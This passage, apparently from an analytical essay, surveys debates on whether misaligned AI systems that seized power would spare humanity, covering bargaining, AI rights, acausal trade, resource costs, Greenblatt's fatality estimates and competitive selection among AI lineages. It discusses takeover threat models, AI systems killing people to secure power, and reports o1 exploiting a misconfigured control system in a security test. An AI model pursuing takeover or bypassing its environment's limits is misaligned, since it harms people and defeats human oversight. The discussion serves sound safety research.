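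Fearon's theory also explains why wars happen even though a deal would be better for everyone. The two sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI system thinks it has a 99% chance and people think they have a 50% chance, then with the same costs as before it will demand at least 94% and they will demand at least 45%. These demands add up to more than 100%, so no deal can meet both. The AI system could demonstrate its strength, but this might cause damage or teach people how to defend themselves. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a paper by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that such disagreements are especially likely between people and AI systems because people find it hard to measure AI capabilities and interpret AI systems.

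Greater intelligence would not necessarily prevent bargaining from failing. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the choice that turns out best from the best choice given what someone knows at the time. A union that demands a large pay rise may be making a sensible bet that the company can afford it. If the company can't, both sides lose money in a strike, although neither reasoned badly.

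Goldstein also expects AI systems to have trouble committing to a bargain. Suppose an AI system has a 60% chance of winning a conflict with people this year and will have a 99.9% chance in ten years. It could agree to leave people a 40% share now, but in ten years it would have a strong reason to demand nearly all of that back. If people foresee this, they may prefer to fight while they still have a chance.

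### Legal rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose a legal remedy. They start from a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side has reason to attack even though both would be better off at peace. Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and a war in which both attack is worth 1 to each. If only one side attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, attacking earns a side 1 more than staying peaceful, so both attack and end up with 1 instead of 3.

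Threatening to punish the AI system would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off or reprogram it. A legal right not to be switched off would be more likely to help, but people could not credibly promise to honour it. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, so an AI system would not need to be conscious to have them.

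Nobody could enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue. Salib and Goldstein rely on many small deals instead. For example, people might provide computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Each deal makes both sides slightly better off and gives them more to lose from a war. If future trade adds 5 to the value of peace in the example, peace is worth 8 to each side, while an attack on a peaceful opponent is still worth only 4. A side that expected to be attacked would still do better by attacking, so trade would not produce peace unless each side also trusted the other to stay peaceful.

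In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Salib said that if AI systems were treated as property, those that wanted power could get it only by seizing it. Legal rights would give them another way to pursue their goals. But rights would also let them save and invest, and in the earlier example of compound growth, AI systems that started with 1% of all capital owned most of it within a century. Rights could therefore make a violent takeover less likely but a gradual one more likely.

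The proposal works best for AI systems of roughly human ability, the kind Salib and Goldstein mainly consider. They argue that people will have something to sell for longer than many expect, partly because people may remain better at a few valuable tasks. But if trade with people eventually added only half a point to the value of peace for a superintelligence, it would value peace at 3.5 and an attack at 4. It could also ignore any court that ruled against it.

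Other AI systems might then have to enforce the law. If they relied on contracts and property among themselves, they might worry that robbing humans would set a precedent. History is not very encouraging, because European powers often respected one another's property while taking land from people too weak to stop them.

### Strangers the AI might have to answer to

An AI system might gain very little by killing everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the system's resources. If so, even a slight fear of someone more powerful could outweigh the gain. The commenter still thinks a takeover might well kill billions, because building as fast as possible would wreck the places where people live.

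An expanding AI system might eventually meet aliens, and some of them might refuse to deal with anyone who had exterminated its makers. But the aliens would have to find out what had happened and care enough to turn down profitable trades. The AI system could also kill everyone but keep scans of their brains in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, considers this possible but doesn't count it as a bargain between people and AI, because people would be relying on the aliens' kindness.

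The AI system might also suspect that it was in a simulation run by someone who wanted to see how it treated people. Suppose sparing them would use a billionth of its resources, and the simulator's reward for doing so would be worth as much to it as everything it had. Sparing them would then be worthwhile if the chance of a reward were greater than one in a billion.

Soares objects that a simulator could just as easily reward something else, such as ruthless efficiency, so only the difference between the chances matters. If kindness had a three-in-a-billion chance of a reward and ruthlessness had a 2.5-in-a-billion chance, kindness would not be worth the resources it would take. He also expects a superintelligence to recognise the real world, because it contains vastly more computing power than any simulation people could run. This second argument is a good reply to the idea of fooling an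 AI system with simulations built on Earth, but it is less convincing against simulators far more advanced than people, whose resources neither people nor the AI system could estimate.

### Trade between parties who never meet

Some researchers think agents can make deals without any contact, an idea they call *acausal trade*. For example, a distant civilisation might care about creatures like humans, while an AI system on Earth cares only about paperclips. Each works out how the other reasons. The civilisation makes some paperclips because it predicts that the AI system will spare people in return, and the AI system spares them because it predicts that the civilisation will make the paperclips.

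This idea draws on *Newcomb's problem*, a famous puzzle in decision theory. A predictor puts $1,000 in one box, and puts $1 million in another only if it has predicted that the player will leave the first box alone. The player then chooses whether to take both boxes or only the second. The predictor has already acted, so taking both seems to be worth an extra $1,000. But if the predictor is right with probability *q*, people who take only the second box get more on average when

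*q × 1,000,000 > (1 − q) × 1,000,000 + 1,000*

which is true whenever *q* is above 50.05%. Soares favours a family of theories, *logical decision theories*, that recommend taking one box. An agent that follows them considers how its choice is connected to other people's predictions of that choice, even when those predictions lie in the past.

Some people hope that a superintelligence that reasoned in this way would give its makers a few galaxies in return for creating it. Soares thinks they have mistaken a theory of how to get what one wants for a theory of how to behave well. If the predictor filled both boxes whatever it expected, the same agent would take both. Similarly, an AI system has a reason to give people something in return only if they would have refused to release it had they foreseen that it would give them nothing. If they release it because it seems fairly trustworthy, it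 gets more by cheating and keeping the whole universe than by giving them half.

To make such a bargain work, people would have to understand the system's mind well enough to tell a sincere promise from a convincing lie, and to specify what they wanted in terms the system could not misread. Soares argues that anyone who could do this could probably build an AI system that was good to people without a bargain. Someone might reply that a much smaller concession, such as one star, would require much less certainty. One star out of 10²⁰ reachable ones is such a small fraction that even a tiny chance of being held to the deal would justify giving it up. Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule out even that chance by studying the people involved, but he may be overestimating how certain anyone can be.

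Soares objects that distant benefactors would have to give up too much to help people. An AI system that wants paperclips can make them most efficiently where it already is, so it would demand a great deal in return for leaving resources to people. With the same resources, the benefactors could help more creatures in places where a friendly AI system was already in charge. Soares doesn't rule out that they might still trade for something as small as an asteroid.

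### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, generalises the idea that someone else may be watching. His "cosmic host" is whatever being or group of beings has preferences that dominate the cosmos at the largest scale. It might include galactic civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks such a host probably exists, because an infinite universe, a multiverse or a simulation would each make one likely.

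The host could influence places it cannot reach by basing its actions elsewhere on predictions of what agents in those places will do. Its members might also settle on common norms, either because advanced societies tend to reach similar values or because they predict and adjust to one another's choices. Bostrom argues that people would have moral and selfish reasons to respect such norms and to build a superintelligence that behaves as a "good cosmic citizen". He compares this to a traveller who leaves the window open in a shared sleeping compartment because everyone else wants it open, even though he is strong enough to close it.

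An AI system without moral motives would have only the selfish reasons. Some of these may not last, because they depend on the system being unsure of its situation, and it could learn more.

The host's norms might not protect people either. Bostrom lists several ways the host might weigh different interests, including one vote per person and one vote per joule of energy. Under the second rule, people would have almost no say. He suggests that the host might favour AI systems aligned with human values, because people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred, and AI systems with such modest aims would be easier to coexist with. But if most of the host consists of AI systems that escaped their makers' control and ended up sharing a goal, it may prefer that people lose control of their AI systems too.

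A critic writing in 2026 breaks the argument into five assumptions, each depending on the one before. Advanced civilisations must be rational in some recognisable sense, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole. Those preferences must give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 50% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be about 3%.

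The critic gives reasons to doubt several of the steps. Advanced civilisations might hide from one another, lose interest in the outside world, or lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Very different minds might be unable to predict one another. Civilisations that did meet could check each other's behaviour only near their shared border, so an AI system could agree to treat weaker creatures well and then break the agreement deep inside its own territory, where the Earth would be.

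Even a 3% chance would matter to an AI system that could spare people for a billionth of its resources. But the system would also need a reason to think the host wanted people spared, and nobody has evidence about what the host wants.

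## Whether a small amount of concern for humans would be enough

An AI system that feared nobody might still spare people because it cared about them slightly. Whether this concern would protect anyone depends partly on how much the system would have to give up to act on it.

### What it costs to spare people

The Earth catches only the sunlight that falls on its disc. If *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the Sun, its share of the Sun's output is

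*πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)²*

With a radius of 6,370 km and a distance of 150 million km, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. People use about 20 trillion watts for everything from heating to transport, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Their bodies need far less. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky calculates that 8 billion people at 100 watts each run on 800 billion watts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of what the Sun gives off. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

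These are shares of a single star, and a system from Earth might reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars. Even giving people the whole Sun would use up almost none of them. Delay would lose the system many more. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop the training of models on human ratings, discusses this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth are a more likely danger to people than a Dyson swarm. Factories give off heat, for example, and enough of them could boil the oceans. To keep people alive, the system would have to slow down, and while it waited, the expansion of the universe would carry some galaxies out of its reach.

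The loss is easy to estimate. According to *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, a rocket leaving now could get as far as a galaxy at a redshift of 1.7, which is roughly 16 billion light-years away today. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer, because a rocket near the speed of light would have covered that distance during the year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so for short delays

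*share of reachable resources lost ≈ 3 × years of delay ÷ 16 billion*

Delaying space expansion by a year would lose about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of everything within reach, and delaying it by a month would lose about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹. On Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count of reachable galaxies, these losses are about three-quarters and one-fifteenth of a galaxy, respectively.

Some AI systems would lose less by delaying their expansion into space. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) points out that a civilisation would gain little by expanding beyond its own cluster of galaxies if it valued only places it could stay in contact with. Gravity holds the cluster together, so a short delay would put hardly any of it out of reach.

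In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers three ways an AI system could keep people alive. It could do most of its building in space and leave the Earth habitable. It could wreck the Earth but move people into shelters before conditions became deadly. Or it could scan people's brains and keep them only as digital minds.

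| Option | Likely delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Earth habitable | Under a year | Under 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Move people into shelters | Under a month | Under 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Keep people only as digital minds | About two days | 10⁻¹² |

Greenblatt guessed the delays for the Earth and the shelters, then used the formula to convert them into shares. For digital minds he guessed the share directly, at about a trillionth, which leaves only two days to scan 8 billion brains. In the discussion under his post, he accepted that rounding people up for scanning might take about as long as for shelters. If so, digital minds would save the system very little compared with shelters.

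All of this assumes that the AI system is patient. If it valued each year 1% less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it wanted by about 0.08%, roughly 50 million times the reduction from lost galaxies. Greenblatt notes that impatient systems would also have less reason to take over, since much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they succeeded.

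### Why a strange mind might still be a little kind

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI system completely indifferent to humans would kill everyone, because it could use the energy in plants and animals, and because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might threaten it. A commenter replied that the system could assign several AI guards to every person and still use much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares's reasons may therefore be too weak to show that a system that cared even slightly about humans would kill them.

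Christiano finds it plausible that even a mind with mostly alien goals would care a little about humans. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100. Christiano points out that people willingly spend more than that on many things, including avoiding harm to strangers and respecting gods they doubt exist. A millionth is $100 million, and a single large wildlife charity can spend more than that.

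Christiano is talking about a concern for helping weak creatures that already exist to get what they want. Someone who was kind in this sense would care what the actual cows wanted, while someone who merely enjoyed the look of cows could replace them with prettier ones. People do kill cows for some gain, but Christiano doubts that they would do it for a gain of one part in a trillion.

Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and one case is weak evidence about whether other intelligent minds would be kind. Christiano gives several reasons for thinking that human kindness is not just an accident. A mind with many different goals has many chances for at least one of them to be kind. Evolution and training put little pressure on a mind to lose a goal that uses only a trillionth of its resources. Language models also learn from human writing, and developers reward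 them for treating people well.

Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a series of accidents. Early humans lived among relatives, needed to trade favours, and used their own feelings to work out what others were thinking. An AI system would have a different history. Christiano replies that if so many separate factors made humans kinder, kindness looks less like a fluke, because other minds would have their own pressures towards it. This is a good reply to the claim that kindness in AI is almost impossible, but how probable it is remains very uncertain.

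Christiano takes one difference between evolution and training more seriously. Humans became powerful before evolution had much time to reshape them as intelligent creatures, while developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. Long training could remove kindness if being kind lowered a system's score. A system trained for years to win ruthless trading contests might lose its kindness, while one trained to help patients might keep it.

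Human behaviour towards animals is also a mixed precedent. People give more than a millionth of their income to protecting animals, but they spend far more on eating them. An AI that devoted a millionth of its concern to people could likewise have another use for them that it cared about a thousand times more.

### The billionaire's $77

Yudkowsky disputes the view that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares them to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. The Earth receives a tiny share of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Most people who asked him for $77 would not get it, even though he would never miss the money. He could not give $77 to even three billion causes, and there are far more possible causes than that. Arnault might buy a $77 biscuit if he wanted one, but his wealth would not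 be why he wanted it.

The example supports Yudkowsky's narrow claim that an AI system with no concern for people would not spare them just because it was rich. It works less well against Christiano, who assumes the AI would have a little concern. Commenters on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times the $77. One also objected that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. Another commenter replied that Arnault supports causes he has chosen, and that a superintelligence would have no special reason to choose humanity. There might also be many obsolete AI systems, each with as good a claim to a planet as people have.

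Yudkowsky also considers whether an AI system might be easygoing and need only a few billion watts. He expects companies to keep building more ambitious ones, because an AI that gives up easily is less profitable. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the software it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system and used it to start a new copy of the software that would output the secret file. This shows persistence on a set task. Wanting all the Sun's energy would require a much more open-ended goal, though Yudkowsky argues that a mind with a hundred untidy goals would probably have at least one that more energy could always advance a little further.

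### Concern that people would hate

According to Soares, making a superintelligence care about people even slightly is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He and Yudkowsky think the hard part is producing the right kind of concern, and a system can get that wrong however much or little it cares.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical system that wants "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a small budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it counted all animals as people to a nearly equal degree, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Or it might put digital copies of everyone into a simulation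 and leave them alone, and the first to master the software could become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many ways such a future could go wrong, and do not predict any of them.

They also expect a system's goals to interfere with one another. People who love nature might still want to get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, or give an anaesthetic to an animal that a parasite is eating alive. Similarly, an AI system that wanted to preserve humans could also want to change parts of human nature. Partial alignment could therefore produce a distorted version of human values wherever the system applied them, rather than giving those values a small share of the universe.

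Christiano finds this much too pessimistic, because someone who tried to help creatures and found that they hated it would normally try something else. He thinks that respecting people's choices and leaving them alone is a fairly natural way to be kind, and that a system would not need a complete theory of human wellbeing to recognize that people do not want to die. If it was unsure whether its help would do good, it could help less.

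Soares replies that people's wishes are inconsistent, so a system could lead them, with their agreement at each step, to a life they would have rejected at the start. He accepted during the exchange that some kind of concern for existing creatures might be fairly common among minds, and that a misaligned system might therefore keep people and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano's reply is a stronger argument that people would survive than that they would live well afterwards, because almost any attempt to respect their wishes would rule out killing them, but much subtler mistakes could ruin their lives over a few centuries.

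If an AI system can have a trillionth part of kindness toward humans, it can also have that much spite. A commenter on *The Sun is big* complains that people who expect AI to spare humanity seldom mention fates worse than death. Christiano considers spite less likely than kindness, because spite would not help a model score well in training. That argument is weaker if developers train many systems against one another, since a reputation for revenge can help a system compete.

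### Sharing resources or spending them all on the best use

Even if an AI system cares about people in the right way, it may give them nothing. Suppose it cares only about people and paperclips, and gives people a weight *w* of one in a million. The share *x* of its resources that it spends on people depends on whether its utility is *logarithmic*, so that each doubling of a share adds the same amount of utility, or *linear*, so that each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last.

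With logarithmic utility, the system maximises

*U = w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − x)*

The best choice is the point where moving a little more to people gains exactly as much as it loses:

*w ÷ x = (1 − w) ÷ (1 − x)*

This gives *x = w*, so the system devotes a millionth of everything to people. By Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count, that is about 4,100 galaxies, over 5,000 times what a year's delay would lose.

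With linear utility, the system maximises

*U = w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x)*

Moving one unit of resources from paperclips to people gains 0.000001 in value and loses 0.999999. The best share to spend on people, *x*, is therefore 0, and it would still be 0 if the weight on people, *w*, were 0.49. The system cares about people but never spends anything on them, because paperclips are always a better use of the next unit. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares this to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the basket with apples.

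The logarithmic formula is generous to people. It treats giving them nothing as infinitely bad, so the system will always give them something, however small *w* is. The linear formula is harsh, because it treats concern for people as a demand for as much human happiness per unit of energy as possible. A system might instead want one particular thing, that the people who already exist should not die. It would then spare them if

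*value of their survival > cost of sparing them*

If a superintelligent AI values humanity's survival at a millionth of everything it could ever have, it will easily accept a year's delay in expanding through space to save people. But if it places a fixed value on humanity's survival, its choice can change as it discovers how much it could have. Suppose it values humanity as much as a thousand stars. With 10²⁰ stars in reach, even a month's delay would lose it the equivalent of 1.6 billion stars, so it lets people die. Concern that seems strong in a small laboratory could therefore be far too weak once the system can reach other galaxies.

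Greenblatt means the proportional kind of concern. He argues that humans often have it, and that even fairly committed utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Critics under his post reply that humans are bad at taking large numbers seriously, and that a superintelligence would be unlikely to share this weakness. But people often treat killing as something they must not do, without weighing it against what they would gain, so refusing to kill for a galaxy need not be a mistake about numbers.

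Evidence from present models doesn't settle which kind of concern an AI system would have. Mazeika and colleagues assumed a logarithmic formula when they measured how models value numbers of lives, so their results cannot show that models care in that way. A mind whose parts bargain with one another might act as though its utility were logarithmic, because each part would insist on a share. A mind that compared all its options on one scale would be more likely to act as though its utility were linear. If Soares is right that early AI minds will be a mess, what happens to people could depend on how that mess is resolved.

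Acting on a small concern may also require many decisions. The commenter who compared peaches and apples suggests that a model might choose to save the Earth if someone asked it once, but change its mind during a long project. If it had a 10% chance of continuing at each of ten stages, its chance of finishing would be one in ten billion. This assumes that it reconsiders from scratch at each stage. A system that could commit to a plan would be much more likely to finish.

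### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt tried to combine these considerations into an estimate of how many people would die if misaligned AI took over. He describes his post as "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, and all his percentages are personal judgements. They are still useful for seeing where the disagreements matter.

He begins with industrial growth and puts the chance that the AI systems would have at least a small reason to keep people alive at about 85%. The reason could be their own concern or trade with someone else who cared, of the kinds discussed in the previous section. He then allows about a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough:

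- The systems might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay.
- Several systems might be racing one another, so that any system that slowed down would lose a large part of its resources to the others.
- A system might have so many tiny goals that it never got round to this one.

Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He raises this figure somewhat to account for the roughly 30% chance that the systems care a good deal about people, by which he means more than one part in a thousand. He raises it a little more in case they don't want rapid industrial growth at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

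Greenblatt then considers two other causes of death. The first is that AI systems might want to kill people, or alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Training could produce such a goal because people feature so heavily in it. He thinks this is unlikely, since a system that thought its goals over would probably not keep such a specific one. The second is that killing people might help the systems win or hold on to power, especially if they were only slightly stronger than humanity.

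| Cause of death | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| A wish to kill or remake people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

The takeover figures apply if industrial growth does not cause extinction. Together the three causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of deaths. Overall, he therefore expects about half of everyone alive to die, averaged over outcomes that range from almost no deaths to extinction.

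His later comments show how much the result depends on trade. He gave about a 35% chance that AI systems would, without trade, care enough to spend one part in ten billion on people's survival. He gave trade about a 75% chance of securing that survival, provided that the systems cared about such deals and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are linked, because both are more likely if kindness is common among minds.

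Someone who rejects the arguments for trade would be left with the 35%. After the same allowance for the possibility that a small reason isn't enough, the chance that such a reason saves people from industrial growth falls from about 70% to 28%. Greenblatt became less hopeful after the discussion and raised his estimates to around a 35% chance that industrial growth kills more than half of all people, and around a 25% chance that it causes something like extinction.

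### Objections to the estimate

The dispute about peaches and apples matters for the 85%. Greenblatt treats a small reason as enough unless something goes wrong. The critic thinks a small preference would normally achieve nothing unless the AI system had some special feature that made it share its resources. Greenblatt replies that he counts a reason as "small" only if the system would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on it. This makes his reasoning consistent, but the disagreement is then about the 85%, because the critic would say that very few systems have reasons of that kind.

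Another commenter lists two ways a system could care about people and still let them die. It might have a huge number of other small concerns and be unwilling to slow down for any of them, because slowing down for all of them would mean giving up too much. Or it might consider each block of resources separately and always find something slightly better to do with it than help people. The commenter accepts that proportional concern is possible but sees no reason to think it more likely than these alternatives.

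Several people thought Greenblatt had underestimated deaths during the takeover. Human coups partly reassured him, because they usually kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Critics replied that coup leaders limit the killing because they want a population to rule, which an AI system might not want. A system only slightly more capable than humanity would also face threats from missile strikes and rival AI projects. Once it had enough robots to manage without people, releasing a deadly virus could make the rest of its plan much simpler.

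Greenblatt answers that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, while a system that waited could quietly build power. He cites *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI systems kill people only when doing so no longer makes much difference to their success. His answer works best for a system that can safely wait. Rival AI systems might not wait, because another could strike first, and Greenblatt agrees that mass deaths become more likely when there are many rogue systems in different situations. One commenter suggested that a system might start a nuclear war to gain an advantage. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than a quarter of all people, though someone who expected a severe nuclear winter would give a higher estimate.

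There was also disagreement about what counts as dying. Greenblatt counts scanning a person's brain without consent as death unless the person would be fine with it after thinking it over. A commenter expected even AI systems that cared about people to prefer scans, since these would be easier to trade. Greenblatt thought that a system that cared at all about respecting people's preferences would use the few extra resources needed to keep their bodies alive. Readers who regard a digital copy as a different person should probably expect more deaths than he does.

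The percentages may also be less stable than they look. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated a 50% chance that AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, but at other times put it at about a third and at 20%. A reader of Greenblatt's post doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number. Most of the inputs to these estimates can't be checked against a track record, and changing one's view of trade or proportional concern can shift the result by tens of percentage points.

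Greenblatt thinks moderate disagreements about the total should not change what people do, because a takeover would leave humanity disempowered even if everyone survived. Someone who cares mainly about their own lifespan might disagree. Without new medicine they will die of old age, so they might accept a 50% risk of an early death for a chance of living for centuries, but refuse a 90% risk. Greenblatt's figures alone do not support such a bet, because Greenblatt counts people as survivors even if the AI system keeps them alive in conditions they would never have chosen.

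## What competition among AI systems would do to their goals

An AI system's concern for people would protect them only as long as the system and its successors kept that concern. No rival would put pressure on the system's goals in a single-power future, but in a many-power future, systems whose goals helped them grow would hold an increasing share of the resources, even if no system ever changed its goals.

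### How selection works on goals

Biologists describe this kind of change with the *replicator equation*. Suppose a lineage, meaning a system together with its copies and successors, holds a share *x* of all resources. Then

*rate of change of x = x × (the lineage's growth rate − the average growth rate)*

so its share rises for as long as it grows faster than average. If there are only two lineages and *s* is the difference between their growth rates, the smaller but faster one draws level after

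*ln(starting ratio) ÷ s*

Suppose one lineage of AI systems pursues only growth, starts with a millionth of all resources, and grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else. It holds half of all resources after ln(1,000,000) ÷ 0.01, or about 1,400 years, and 99% about 460 years later.

How quickly selection removes a goal depends on how much the goal slows a system's growth. Suppose AI systems' resources grow by 10% a year and most systems spend a billionth of their income on keeping people alive. A lineage that spent nothing on people would gain on the others by only one part in ten billion a year. If it started with a millionth of their resources, it would need about 138 billion years to match them, which is ten times the present age of the universe. Selection would therefore have almost no effect on concern for people that required so little. But concern that made a system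 refuse to seize land, or wait before expanding, could slow its growth far more.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

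Countries today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suggests that they may be able to do this only temporarily. Technology now changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage of it. If progress eventually stopped, selection could catch up.

### When the speed of light limits growth

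In the 1,400-year example, resources can keep growing by a fixed percentage. A civilisation spreading through space could not manage this for long, because nothing travels faster than light. Its territory would grow at most like the volume of a sphere, with the cube of time, so that

*yearly growth rate = 3 ÷ years since expansion began*

After 1,000 years territory grows by 0.3% a year, and after a million years by 0.0003%. A lineage could then keep growing a percentage point faster than the others only by taking territory from them. The outcome would depend on which lineages reached new territory first and whether they could keep it.

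*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the race for new territory. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first keeps them. If any colonists can multiply while pulling ahead of the frontier, their descendants become the new frontier. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and mostly spares the slow-burning trunks. In the end, those at the front put everything into staying there, and on average only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to settle another.

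Selection needs many generations to have this effect. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so they go through many generations. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a single solar system launches probes directly at every reachable galaxy, so there are few. *Space races* draws this contrast, but cautions that Armstrong and Sandberg's design is not optimised for speed, so civilisations under competitive pressure might settle space differently. *Relativistic Colonization* proposes a method that its author considers more efficient than launching every probe from one system. If the fastest method involves more stops, Hanson's model would fit better.

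### Races that everyone would rather avoid

In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often confuse. The first is that competition can leave everyone worse off, so they would all benefit from an agreement to stop. He gave Hanson's race as an example. The second is that good goals can put an agent at a disadvantage, and the agents who benefit from this have no reason to make such an agreement.

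Suppose two AI systems each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can burn part of what it owns to win a larger share of the new galaxy. If one burns *a* and the other burns *b*, the first ends up with

*(0.5 − a) + a ÷ (a + b)*

If one burns 0.25 of a galaxy, the other does best by burning the same amount. They then split the second galaxy evenly, and each finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it evenly and burn almost nothing, each would have finished with almost a whole galaxy.

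Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced AI systems could agree to avoid much of this waste, but they would also have to agree on how to divide what they saved. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* asks why AI systems would ever fail to agree if they could make their commitments depend on one another's and had no private information. According to *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, part of the answer is that there is no strong reason to expect them to share a procedure for deciding what is fair. One might commit to demanding 60% of the new galaxy while the other commits to demanding half.

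Timing also matters, because an agreement to slow down would have to come while most of the agents still wanted something other than expansion. Late in the race Hanson describes, selection has left a frontier of colonists who mainly value staying at the frontier, and they would see little point in such an agreement. They therefore fit Carlsmith's second problem better than his first. In a later paper, Hanson (2008) argues that which "personalities" win depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

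### Whether good goals are a handicap

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers whether agents with good goals can copy whatever strategy wins power. A system that wants happy people and a system that wants paperclips could mine the same asteroids and build the same probes, and differ only in what they finally make. If systems with good goals start with 99% of all resources and copy their rivals well, they should finish with about 99%. Competition would then favour no goal over another, because systems with different goals would behave the same way until the competition ended.

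Christiano, Carlsmith and others have pointed out many ways in which this could fail:

- Developers may find it easier to build AI systems and institutions that pursue something measurable, such as profit, than ones that pursue human welfare.
- Agents with simple goals may find it easier to work together.
- Good agents may refuse to lie, steal or enslave anyone, even when it would help them win.
- They may have to protect people, who need air and food and can die in a plague, while a rival has only machines to protect.
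- They may be open to manipulation if they want people to stay in touch with the world, and some bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones.
- They may spend time and resources on thinking before they act and on making sure that their successors share their goals.
- They may want to enjoy some of their wealth now instead of investing all of it.
- They may pay for things that benefit everyone, such as protection against extinction, while smaller groups contribute nothing.

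Threats are another difficulty for strategy-stealing, which works best when one side's loss is always the other's gain. A war can destroy what both sides want, which helps the side that cares less about the destruction. Suppose a cautious AI system values its own victory at 3, its rival's at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. Its reckless rival values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. Each gets one chance to attack, and the cautious system goes first. An attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of victory and otherwise destroys both. If neither attacks, each has a 50% chance of winning peacefully.

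For the cautious system, attacking is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8. If it waits, its rival will attack, because 1.8 is better than the 1.5 the rival could expect from peace. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. Surrendering is worth 2, so the cautious system surrenders. Copying its rival's recklessness would have left it worse off by its own standards.

A system with terrible goals might have these handicaps too, if it refuses to lie or has something fragile to protect. Carlsmith concedes that it is slightly unfair to search every possible goal for one that would beat good goals, since real competition might never produce it. The assumption could be false in general but still roughly true of the rivals that actually appear.

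### Locusts

The rivals that most worry Carlsmith are "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A system that wanted paperclips would sign a treaty against burning galaxies, since it could make paperclips out of them. Locusts would refuse to sign because they want to burn galaxies to grow faster.

Suppose one side in the race for the second galaxy is a locust and burns its entire half of the first. The other side does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy, which wins it only 29% of the new one. It finishes with 0.59 of a galaxy in total, compared with 0.75 against an ordinary rival. If it burned its entire half too, it would win half the new galaxy and finish with 0.5, the same as if it had never competed.

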